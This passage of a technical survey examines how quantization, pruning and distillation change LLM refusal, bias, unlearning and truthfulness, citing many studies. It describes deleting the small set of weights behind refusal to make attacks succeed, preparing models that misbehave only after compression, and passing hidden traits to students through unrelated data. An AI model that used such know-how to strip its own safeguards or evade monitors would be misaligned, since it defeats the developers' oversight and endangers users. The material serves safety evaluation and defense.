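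| Change in compliance, 4-bit build against original (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | **+6.2** | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | **−10.3** | +3.8 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen2.5-3B became easier to push into a harmful reply, while Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks (the 10-point drop already described). The 8-bit null builds showed no significant shift in either setting.

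Kaya first noticed the Llama effect on 200 other prompts, where compliance fell by 14.5 points, and then tested it on the 400 fresh ones. The second test mattered because the 4-bit Qwen3-4B had complied 10 points more often than the original model on the first 200 prompts, and most of that difference disappeared on the fresh ones.

Quantization did not make Llama better at recognizing harm. The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2 percent against 9.5, though this comparison was exploratory. Its refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. General damage to the model does not explain the two shifts either. MXFP4 reduced predictive accuracy more than any other format in all three models, yet it left Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour under a forced start almost unchanged.

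The result also depends on the test. When Kaya started Llama's replies to the same jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", the 10-point drop shrank to 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant. A developer who had run only this test would have reported that 4-bit Llama behaved like the original.

### What the altered errors rule out

The weights of a 4-bit build are the original weights, W, plus rounding errors, E. Any disturbance as large as E might have made Llama more reluctant and Qwen2.5-3B more pliable. To check this, Kaya made 16-bit models with altered versions of E and ran them through the same tests.

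| Build | Llama-3.2-3B, free start | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| Real error in a 16-bit model (W + E) | −10.7 | +4.8 |
| Gaussian noise of equal size, three draws | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 |
| Shuffled error, three draws | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 |
| Mirrored error (W − E) | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Half the error | −5.8 | +2.7 |
| Twice the error | −17.8 | +10.7 |

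The 16-bit model with the real error reproduced both shifts, so the shifts do not come from 4-bit arithmetic or the software that handles 4-bit files. The Gaussian builds replace E with random noise of the same size. If only size mattered, they would have moved each model about as far as the real build did and in the same direction, but they did not. Shuffling keeps the same error values within each group of 64 but assigns them to different weights, which tests whether the mix of large and small errors is enough or their placement also matters. The shift in the shuffled builds averaged close to zero for Qwen2.5-3B but about half the real shift for Llama, so part of the effect in Llama may not depend on exact placement.

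Under the mirrored build, W − E, which reverses every error, both models moved away from refusal. If any disturbance pushed them towards refusal, this build would have done so too. Neither shift is significant alone, but each mirrored build differs clearly from the corresponding real one. In the scaled builds, the effect grows almost in proportion to the error, and Llama's is already considerable at half the error.

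A standard first-order approximation fits this pattern:

shift ≈ a × (g · E)

Here a is the factor by which Kaya scaled the error, and g lists how sensitive the compliance rate is to a small change in each weight. The product g · E multiplies each weight's error by the sensitivity for that weight and adds up the results. Reversing the sign of E reverses the sign of the sum, doubling E doubles the sum, and random errors can make the sum positive or negative.

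Kaya describes both shifts as specific to the rounding error. Llama's six random builds have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real build's −10.3 lies less than two standard deviations from their average. The experiment shows that this particular set of errors pushes Llama towards refusal, but not that rounding in general does. Another set of errors of the same size could push it away from refusal.

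### Why audits disagree

If each build has its own error, two audits can reach opposite results on one model without either being wrong. Kadadekar found that the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 and 21 points less often than the baseline. In Kaya's tests of the same model, compliance rose by an insignificant 1.0 point with AWQ and fell by 5.2 points with GPTQ. The studies also used different prompts and scoring, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the build, but it does show that the label "GPTQ, 4-bit" predicts little about how a build will behave.

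The two studies agree better on Q4_K_M. Using a judge, Kadadekar found no change above 2.7 points in six models, and Kaya measured −1.2 for Qwen2.5-3B and +2.5 for Llama. Extra bits do not explain this, because simple rounding with the same 5.0 bits per weight shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points. These small changes are a reason to try Q4_K_M first, but it still needs testing, because Kaya's interval for Llama reaches +6.0 and the Q4_K_M builds changed the label on 11.5 and 15.8 percent of prompts.

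Studies have reported mixed results since at least 2024, when Hong, Duan and colleagues published *Decoding Compressed Trust*. According to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), that paper found that compression could weaken or strengthen refusal, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found similarly mild effects in about 322,000 replies from nine models. With 4-bit AWQ, the attack success rate stayed level or fell in seven of the nine. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least robust model to begin with, where the rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent.

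Prasad and Pal also varied the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Higher temperatures made the vulnerable models much less consistent, even where the average success rate of attacks barely changed. Decision instability reached up to 53 percent at a temperature of 1.0, and quantization did not systematically add to it. So for these models, a test at temperature zero may differ from real use more because of temperature than because of quantization.

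Some apparent losses of safety after quantization are losses of coherence. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that a 4-bit build of Qwen3-1.7B complied with 77.6 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 56.7 percent for the original. But 42 percent of the 4-bit build's replies to those requests were repetitive enough to count as incoherent, compared with 3 percent for the original, and a judge can easily mistake a rambling reply for a compliant one. The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent, and its 4-bit build complied with deceptive requests 11 percentage points more often. With 300 prompts, this difference is probably real, though the 8-bit build's rate also changed by 4.3 points.

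### Which answers change

The sign of a shift may be hard to predict, but the prompts at risk are less of a mystery. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, took up the margin that Dutta and colleagues had linked to flipped answers, here written m. As *Sirius-Tiamat* summarizes their result, quantization changes the margin roughly in a straight line:

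m′ ≈ c × m + b

The factor c is usually below one, so margins shrink. The fitted line predicted how many answers would flip in 16 language models. Shrinking alone cannot flip an answer, because the original answer stays ahead. An answer flips only when the offset b, or random scatter around the line, outweighs the remaining margin, which happens most easily when the original margin was small. In the small decision model that *Sirius-Tiamat* tested, c stayed close to one at 4 bits and the damage came from a downward offset and scatter, so the linear relationship holds more generally than the shrinkage does.

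*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found the same concentration on close decisions in AI agents that call software tools. The quantized agents mostly made the originals' occasional mistakes more often, and the paper classed only 0.18 percent of failures as new. This would help explain why SmolLM3-3B degraded most in Prasad and Pal's study, because a model that often nearly complies has more of these close decisions.

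In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that, across models of 7 to 70 billion weights, different 3- and 4-bit methods do the most damage on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. This need not contradict Kaya, who measured the direction in which behaviour moved rather than the size of the error on each text. Different methods can cause large errors on the same inputs and still push the answers in different directions.

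### Internal signals that failed to give warning

Since quality scores can miss lost refusals, one might look for a warning inside the network, starting with the *refusal direction*. As a network processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in these activations. Removing that direction largely stops a model from refusing.

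Kadadekar compared the refusal direction before and after quantization and found a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every quantized build, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Three other probes did no better at separating dangerous builds from harmless ones. One showed that neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true of the AWQ and GPTQ builds in general, not just the dangerous ones.

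A cosine shows that the direction is still there, but not how far a given prompt moves the network along it. Kaya measured that distance at the point where the reply begins. The real rounding error moved both models the expected way, Qwen2.5-3B away from refusal and Llama slightly towards it. But a Gaussian build and the MXFP4 build moved Qwen2.5-3B almost as far with no significant rise in compliance. For Llama, the build with twice the error had the largest drop in compliance, yet it moved away from refusal. Across all the builds, the correlation between this movement and behaviour was weak for Llama and not significant for Qwen2.5-3B. Neither the cosine nor the distance moved can replace a test of what the model does.

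Kadadekar had more success with a screen based on the wording of refusals, such as how varied their openings become. It flagged all nine hidden-danger rows and one borderline case, and left 23 of 45 quantized builds in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar tuned the screen on the same builds. It also requires running harmful prompts through the copy, and a tester who has those replies can count the refusals directly.

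### Bias at three and four bits

Quantized copies can lose behaviours other than refusal. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave three models 12,148 questions about people from different social groups. None of the questions contained enough information for an answer, so the correct reply was always that one cannot tell. They ran every question five times at each of five precisions and selected the questions on which the 16-bit original had never given the stereotyped answer.

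| Questions on which a stereotyped answer newly appeared | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

A question counted as affected if it drew at least one stereotyped answer in five runs. The averages that Rath and Maliakkal report imply that affected questions drew the stereotyped answer in roughly nine runs out of ten at 3 bits, so most of these changes are lasting. Selecting questions that start with no stereotyped answers does exaggerate the overall effect, because those questions can only get worse. Across all questions, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5 to 24.2 percent.

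Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was a bad guide to which model had changed most. At 3 bits it rose by 27.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and only 10.2 percent for Mistral-7B, although Mistral developed new stereotyped answers on nearly three times the share of questions. A developer would still have noticed from either rise that the model had changed, but could more easily miss the change in 4-bit Mistral, whose perplexity rose by just 2.8 percent.

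Ferrara's results suggest that a larger and newer model can withstand much heavier quantization. Qwen3.6-27B refused 98 percent of harmful requests at every precision tested, down to about one bit per weight, and its multiple-choice bias score held steady. Yet about a quarter of its open-ended answers contained stereotypes. Ferrara's first judge found that stereotypes became more common with compression, but an independent judge found a nearly constant rate of 24 to 27 percent. The experiment therefore shows a problem that multiple-choice tests miss, but it does not establish that quantization causes it.

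*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found that quantization did the most harm outside English. Most of the audits described here used English prompts.

### Removed knowledge that returns

*Unlearning* is further training intended to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as the text of copyrighted books or dangerous technical information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that quantization can reverse it. In one extreme case, a model retained 13 percent of the targeted knowledge after unlearning, but about 89 percent once it was quantized. The problem affects more than one unlearning method. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of news articles, unlearned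 models retained an average of about 13 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 54 percent at 4 bits.

The usual explanation is that unlearning changes each weight very little, because larger changes would damage the rest of what the model knows. In the example group above, suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 0.12 to 0.11. The quantizer stores both values as 8, so the copy has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. According to *QUAIL* (2026), changes smaller than half the scale can be lost this way.

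A small change to many weights does survive rounding on average, but in a much noisier form. With a scale of 0.05, a change of 0.01 carries about one weight in five across a rounding boundary, and each of those weights then moves by a full 0.05. The 2026 study of news articles therefore treats rounding as a disturbance and examines how sharply the forgetting breaks down when the weights move a little. Both accounts suggest training the model so that the forgetting survives rounding. *QUAIL* does this by pushing changes across the boundaries during unlearning, and it substantially reduced the knowledge that came back at 4 bits.

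Kaya's Llama result is evidence against a general rule that rounding returns a safety-trained model to its earlier, less restrained state, since the 4-bit build became more reluctant. The practical lesson for unlearning is firmer: evidence from the full-precision weights alone does little to show that the 4-bit copies others make will also lack the removed knowledge. People can also exploit rounding by preparing weights that behave well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes them.

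### Very large models and vendor formats

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, and most of it from formats that hobbyists and researchers use. Commercial providers more often serve large models in formats that their chips support directly, such as FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, or NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit one. Published safety comparisons for these formats are scarce. In the accuracy table of its model card, NVIDIA's 4-bit build of Llama 3.1 405B scores within 1 point of the 16-bit original on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science questions and instruction-following, but none of them tests safety.

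Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does include a safety comparison, for an open model with 501 billion weights.

| Beam | 16-bit | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 81.5% | 81.6% | 82.1% |

These are the most reassuring figures available for a model of this size, and they account for over-refusal, since a build that refused everything would do badly on the second row. But they average over many kinds of harm, so opposite changes in different categories could cancel out. Reflection AI also planned for these formats when it designed Beam, and someone else's 4-bit conversion of the same weights would have a different quantization error.

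Providers can also leave the weights alone and round the *KV cache*, the working memory where a model keeps its intermediate results for the conversation so far. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested this on eleven models with up to 72 billion weights and measured the share of each original model's refusals that turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. The larger Mistral-Small-24B was safe at 4 bits, but larger models were not always safe, and Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4 percent of its refusals at 2 bits.

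The label "FP8" is also ambiguous, because its two common versions divide the eight bits differently between a number's range and precision. In tests with real serving software, a Qwen model lost 7.1 percent of its refusals with the more precise version, E4M3, and 30.3 percent with the coarser E5M2. Xu and colleagues trace such losses in some models to the problem of the single large weight in the earlier example. When many channels share one scale, the few with very large values determine it, which leaves only a handful of levels for the smaller values that carry the refusal signal. Giving each channel its own scale restored most refusals in those models, but not in models where the large channels themselves carry the refusal signal.

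Kadadekar (2026), in *Technical Report 145*, also tested E4M3 caches, using three models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report*, a synthesis of that line of work, reports that all twelve comparisons on standard test sets were equivalent within 3 points. Both findings can be correct, because Xu and colleagues counted only lost refusals, whereas a net rate offsets those losses with refusals gained. Qwen-2.5-7B was also unusually fragile, since its refusals had already collapsed at 6 bits.

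## Pruned and distilled models

A pruned model lacks some of the original's weights, unlike a quantized copy, but it still contains much of the network that the developer tested. A distilled model may share nothing with that network except similar answers to the training prompts.

### How a pruner chooses what to delete

*Magnitude pruning* deletes the weights closest to zero. *Wanda*, a method from 2023, also considers how strong each weight's input usually is. It runs a small calibration text through the model and scores the weight from input j to output i as:

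score = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

Here ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over the calibration text. Among the weights that feed one output, Wanda deletes those with the lowest scores. Suppose an output has four weights and the pruner must delete two:

| Weight | Strength of its input | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| −0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
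| 0.10 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights 0.10 and 0.05. Wanda deletes 0.05 and the largest weight, 0.40, because that weight's input is weak. SparseGPT, another common method, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deletions, much as GPTQ compensates for rounding.

*Sparsity* is the share of weights deleted. Some interpretability researchers train networks to be sparse from the start, which is a different procedure from pruning. Unstructured pruning can set any weight in the network to zero, but this doesn't make the model run faster on ordinary chips. The 2:4 pattern, which deletes two of every four consecutive weights, runs faster on chips built for it. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or layers and leaves a smaller, ordinary network. Many safety measurements use unstructured pruning, so they apply to models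 that few companies have a reason to deploy.

If the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve, the error from deleting the smallest ones grows faster than the share deleted. Deleting the smallest 20 percent produces an error of about 6.5 percent of the matrix's size, a little less than the 9 percent that Kaya measured for 4-bit rounding. Deleting the smallest half produces an error of 27 percent.

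### Pruning and quantization at equal size

A developer can halve the size of a 16-bit model by quantizing it to 8 bits or by deleting half its weights. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on three models with 13 billion weights, using a general-knowledge test and eight measures of trustworthiness, including privacy, toxicity and fairness. The 8-bit versions lost less than 3 points on every measure, while versions with 2:4 pruning, which deletes two of every four weights, lost more than 5 points on at least three. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) likewise found that pruned models began to differ clearly from the original when about 40 percent of their weights were deleted, while quantized models of similar size did not.

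These results favour quantization for a developer who needs a model of a given size, but they don't show that quantization is harmless. Quantizing to 8 bits changes a model so little that Kaya used it for null builds, but the 3-bit GPTQ build that Hong and colleagues tested lost about 50 points on toxicity.

### The small share of weights behind refusal

Researchers can also use pruning to find out which weights a behaviour depends on. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored each weight of Llama-2-7B-chat by the absolute value of the weight times the gradient of the model's loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They calculated one score on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions, then deleted weights that scored high on the first but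 not the second. Deleting less than 3 percent of the weights raised the success rate of attacks to nearly 100 percent, while average accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent originally. When they deleted the weights most important for refusal regardless of their score on ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 35 percent, so many of those weights also support general ability.

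*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reduced refusals by a comparable amount while deleting about 1/2,600 as many weights as the earlier method. *SafeEvo* (2026) found refusal circuits with less than 1 percent of the weights in the three base models it examined. Switching off the circuit in Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate from 48 to 91 percent, far more than switching off random parts of the same size.

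Ordinary pruning methods don't target refusal, so these experiments show only that a small deletion can remove it. But they suggest how ordinary pruning might damage refusal by accident. The weights that Wei and colleagues isolated matter little for general text, and a pruner calibrated on general text deletes weights of exactly that kind.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025) partly tested this idea in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They pruned two Llama models to 50 percent sparsity with Wanda, once with general instructions as calibration text and once with refusals. They then attacked the models with harmful requests followed by strings of characters designed to defeat refusal.

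| Attacks that succeeded | Original | Pruned, general text | Pruned, refusal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9% | 24% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% | 13% | 4% |

Calibrating on refusals preserved more resistance in both models. But the test had only 100 harmful requests, and the refusal text came from the same benchmark, so the advantage may be smaller on other kinds of request. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) also protected the parts of the network that refusal depends on. With the same amount of compute, its refusal rates were up to 50 percent higher than with a method that lacked this protection. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tries to remove the weakness by repeatedly deleting the weights that refusal depends on and retraining the model to refuse without them.

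### Refusal at stated levels of sparsity

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) is mainly about an attack in which someone prepares a model to misbehave only after a user prunes it. It also measures how ordinary pruning affects an untampered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Pruning | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Average on five ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 71.2% |
| Magnitude, 20% | 8.0% | 68.2% |
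| SparseGPT, 20% | 9.0% | 69.5% |
| Wanda, 20% | 9.3% | 70.4% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 17.3% | 58.1% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 25.0% | 42.1% |
| Magnitude, 50% | 5.7% | 24.6% |

At 20 percent sparsity, the values in both columns barely change. At 50 percent, SparseGPT more than doubled the success rate of jailbreaks, and the 2:4 pattern more than tripled it, although both remove half the weights. The model in the last row scored zero on the programming and mathematics tests. It appears safer only because it had lost the ability to give useful answers, including harmful ones.

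In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Elluru, Singh and colleagues gave 420 harmful requests to LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that accepts images as well as text. They separated real refusals from incoherent output.

| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | Coherent harmful reply | Coherent refusal | Incoherent reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.0% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| Wanda, 10% | 61.6% | 37.0% | 1.4% |
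| Wanda, 20% | 62.3% | 35.6% | 2.1% |
| Wanda, 30% | 64.4% | 31.7% | 3.8% |
| Wanda, 50% | 56.1% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 64.2% | 33.9% | 1.9% |

A tester who counted only harmful replies would conclude that the 50 percent model was the safest in the table, even though it had lost nearly half its refusals. The drop in refusals at 10 percent sparsity is about eight requests and could easily be chance, but refusals fall at every step after that.

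Elluru and colleagues also tested whether refusal depended on a few identifiable components. They pruned 30 components that seemed critical to refusal and, for comparison, random sets of the same size. The refusal rate was 32.5 percent with the critical components pruned and 32.6 percent with the random sets pruned, so protecting a list of important components may not protect refusal. This doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues, because each component contains many weights and pruning left half of them in place.

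### Pruned models that refuse more

According to the survey *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), pruning generally makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks because deleting weights brings harmful and harmless prompts closer together in the model's internal representation. The results at 50 percent sparsity mostly agree with the survey, but some results at lower sparsity do not.

The best-known study, *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024), placed 225 harmful tasks in each of ten jailbreak templates and pruned only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between words. Llama-2 Chat refused more often at 10 and 20 percent sparsity, with an average gain of 8.5 percent across five categories of harm, but at 30 percent it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna 1.3 also improved, while Mistral Instruct v0.2, which refused least before pruning,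 hardly changed. Incoherent output does not explain the gain, because the scoring counted inadequate attempts as successful jailbreaks.

The sparsity figures in that experiment cover only the attention layers, which hold about a third of the weights of a Llama-2 7B model, so pruning 20 percent of them removes only 6 or 7 percent of the model's weights. The gain in refusals was much smaller on another set of harmful tasks in the same templates, where the original model already refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts. The model at 20 percent sparsity refused 5,706, and the model at 30 percent refused 5,695.

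Deliberate pruning can have a much larger effect. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) deleted weights that contribute to unsafe replies, and the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests rose from 55.7 to 93.2 percent. Wei and colleagues had earlier found a weaker version of this effect when they deleted the weights least relevant to refusal. Whether pruning raises or lowers the refusal rate therefore depends on which weights are deleted, so readers can infer as little about a model's refusals from the label "pruned" as from "4-bit".

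### Truthfulness scores and lie detectors

A truthfulness score can rise because a model has lost knowledge. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) removed units from the layers of Llama-3.2-3B and tested it on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Its score on MC2, the version that measures how much probability the model gives to the true answers, rose from 0.392 to 0.457, while its accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 0.561 to 0.259, close to chance. In the 1B model, MC2 also rose, but the score on the version that requires picking the single correct answer stayed flat, at 0.234 and 0.238. A model that has forgotten a popular misconception may give it less probability without having learned the truth.

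Pruning can also weaken the tools for checking a model. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether a statement was true. After 50 percent pruning with Wanda, even classifiers trained on the pruned model's activations were less accurate on every set of statements, so retraining did not fully make up for the weaker signal. The separation between true and false statements was similar from 20 to 50 percent sparsity and much worse at 65 percent. Fu and colleagues also developed a way to distribute the deletions across layers that preserved more of the signal, and classifiers reached 88 percent accuracy with it at 50 percent sparsity.

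Chhabra and Khalili found that a single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model they tested. Removing it made the models comply, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. In four of the five pruned models, however, the most effective direction came from a different layer or prompt position than in the original model, while in all four quantized models the layer and position stayed the same. A monitor that reads the direction at its original location could therefore be reading the wrong layer or position after pruning.

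Chhabra and Khalili connect this change to the loss of safety. But they measured attacks only on models where they judged that the direction had changed, so they had no unchanged models for comparison.

### Deleting layers and retraining

Deleting whole layers does more damage than these methods, and developers usually follow it with a short round of training, called *healing*. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, tested both steps on four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They deleted between an eighth and a quarter of the layers, choosing those that changed their input least. The original models refused 66 to 97 percent of unsafe prompts, compared with 29 to 51 percent for the pruned models. The pruned models also kept at most 7 percent of their original scores in mathematics and in calling software tools. Dhoka and colleagues identified refusals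 by their wording and did not check whether the other replies were harmful, so the drop in refusals does not mean an equal rise in usable harmful answers.

To heal each pruned model, they trained it on replies written by its unpruned original. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97 percent of unsafe prompts, but also 51 percent of harmless ones. When the training data included refusals, the pruned model relearned both behaviors and refused 59 percent of the harmless prompts. When trained on a different mixture without refusals, it refused only 50 percent of unsafe prompts and 6 percent of harmless ones.

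The model healed without refusal examples failed to refuse half the unsafe prompts, compared with 3 percent for the original, but the paper's balanced score would have hidden this difference. The score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. It was 0.73 for the original and works out to 0.72 for the healed model.

### What a student learns from its teacher

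Healing on the original's replies is a form of distillation, except that the student begins with most of the teacher's weights. More often the student is a separate, smaller model. Its training can use the teacher's text or the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. For a prompt x and a reply y that the teacher wrote, the losses are:

text loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎)

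probability loss = Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₍before t₎) ‖ q(· | x, y₍before t₎) )

Here p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and t runs over the tokens of the reply. The text loss is low when the student gives high probability to each token in the teacher's reply. The probability loss is low when the student gives every possible token about the same probability as the teacher does. Averaged over many replies sampled from the teacher, the text loss equals the probability loss plus a constant that does not depend on the student, so both losses train the student towards the same behaviour. The probabilities carry more information per token, but companies that sell access to closed models rarely provide them in full.

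Both losses are computed only on the training prompts. A student can match its teacher perfectly on mathematics problems and still respond to a request for malware as its own earlier training led it to. Even on the training prompts, Pinsker's inequality allows a sizeable shift in behaviour when the remaining KL divergence is small.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. It writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also released smaller models under names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1 (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). The smaller models did not go through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training with rewards that produced R1's reasoning.

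The students also missed a stage of R1's safety training. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), R1 had a further round of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, and no such training is documented for the students. The students therefore learned from R1 only the safety behaviour that the 800,000 samples demonstrated.

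*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how easily attacks succeeded against the 7-billion-weight Qwen student before any additional safety training.

| Benchmark of harmful requests | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 79.75% |
| StrongREJECT | 67.09% |
| AdvBench | 65.77% |
| WildJailbreak | 54.20% |

The same model solved 82 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, so it had learned to reason without learning to refuse reliably. These rates describe only the student. To measure the safety gap between it and R1, a tester would have to run both on the same prompts with the same judge. The missing training stage is a good reason to expect a gap, but not a basis for estimating its size.

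The comparison depends on which model the student started from, and the sources differ. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. If the student started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comparing it with the Instruct version would make it look as if distillation had removed refusals that the student never had.

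Base models also differ in how vulnerable they are to attack. Before any post-training, attacks in the *SafeEvo* tests succeeded 48 percent of the time against Llama-3-8B and 33 percent of the time against Qwen-2.5-7B. Two models distilled from R1 could retain part of such a difference from their base models. To measure how much, a researcher would have to train both on the same samples and test each before and after training.

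Small and distilled models are not inherently unsafe. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* also fine-tuned the Qwen student on safety examples from different teachers. Examples from the large models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B reduced successful attacks far more than examples the student generated itself. Distillation can pass on safe behaviour if the training data contains enough of it, as the healing experiments also suggest.

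### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering the teacher's replies may not control everything the student learns. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only properly formatted numbers and used them to fine-tune a student built on the same base model. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often, although no animal appeared in its training data. They did not observe this effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

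A short calculation suggests why a shared base matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of how much each output on the training prompts changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, take its product with Δ:

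Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The product is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the training prompts are about. If the teacher and student have different base models, their weights are not close and the approximation fails. The calculation applies less directly to a teacher whose trait comes only from a prompt, because that teacher has the same weights as the student. It also doesn't show that the pull toward the teacher is strong enough to notice.

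Subliminal learning is often unreliable in open models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the subliminal learning experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using 10,000 number sequences per data set. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect depended on the LoRA adapter's *rank*, which sets how many independent directions of change it can learn. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Very low and very high ranks weakened the effect, and training all the weights eliminated it. They also found the effect in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

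The system prompt mattered just as much. One student, trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers when tested with that prompt, up from 8.9 percent before training. With Qwen's default system prompt, it mentioned them in only 0.9 percent. A developer who tested this student only with the default prompt would likely miss a trait that customers using the other prompt would see in nearly every answer.

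The effect may be more than a LoRA artifact. Nief and colleagues note that it has been strong and consistent in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose its training method. In open models, the evidence suggests that the effect is real but fragile. R1's students have different bases from their teacher, so the finding of Cloud and colleagues gives little reason to expect the effect in them. It is more likely in a pruned model retrained on the original model's replies, because the two share most of their weights.

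### Distillation after unlearning

Distilling a model into a student with random starting weights can also eliminate unwanted knowledge. Unlearning often suppresses knowledge without removing it, which is why a little fine-tuning, or in some cases quantization, can bring it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained such a student to imitate a model after unlearning. The student acquired the wanted behaviour but not the suppressed capability.

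Starting the student from random weights was essential to removing the unwanted knowledge. In another experiment, a student that still had this knowledge was trained to imitate a teacher that had never encountered it. The knowledge no longer appeared in the student's outputs, but fine-tuning easily recovered it. Matching a safe teacher's outputs therefore does not erase what a student already knows. If a company distills an unlearned model into an existing Qwen or Llama model, the student will still have whatever it learned in pretraining.

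Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also developed a compromise called UNDO. It partially damages a copy of the unlearned model by adding noise to its weights, then trains the copy to imitate the undamaged model. They report that this made unlearning more robust on a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

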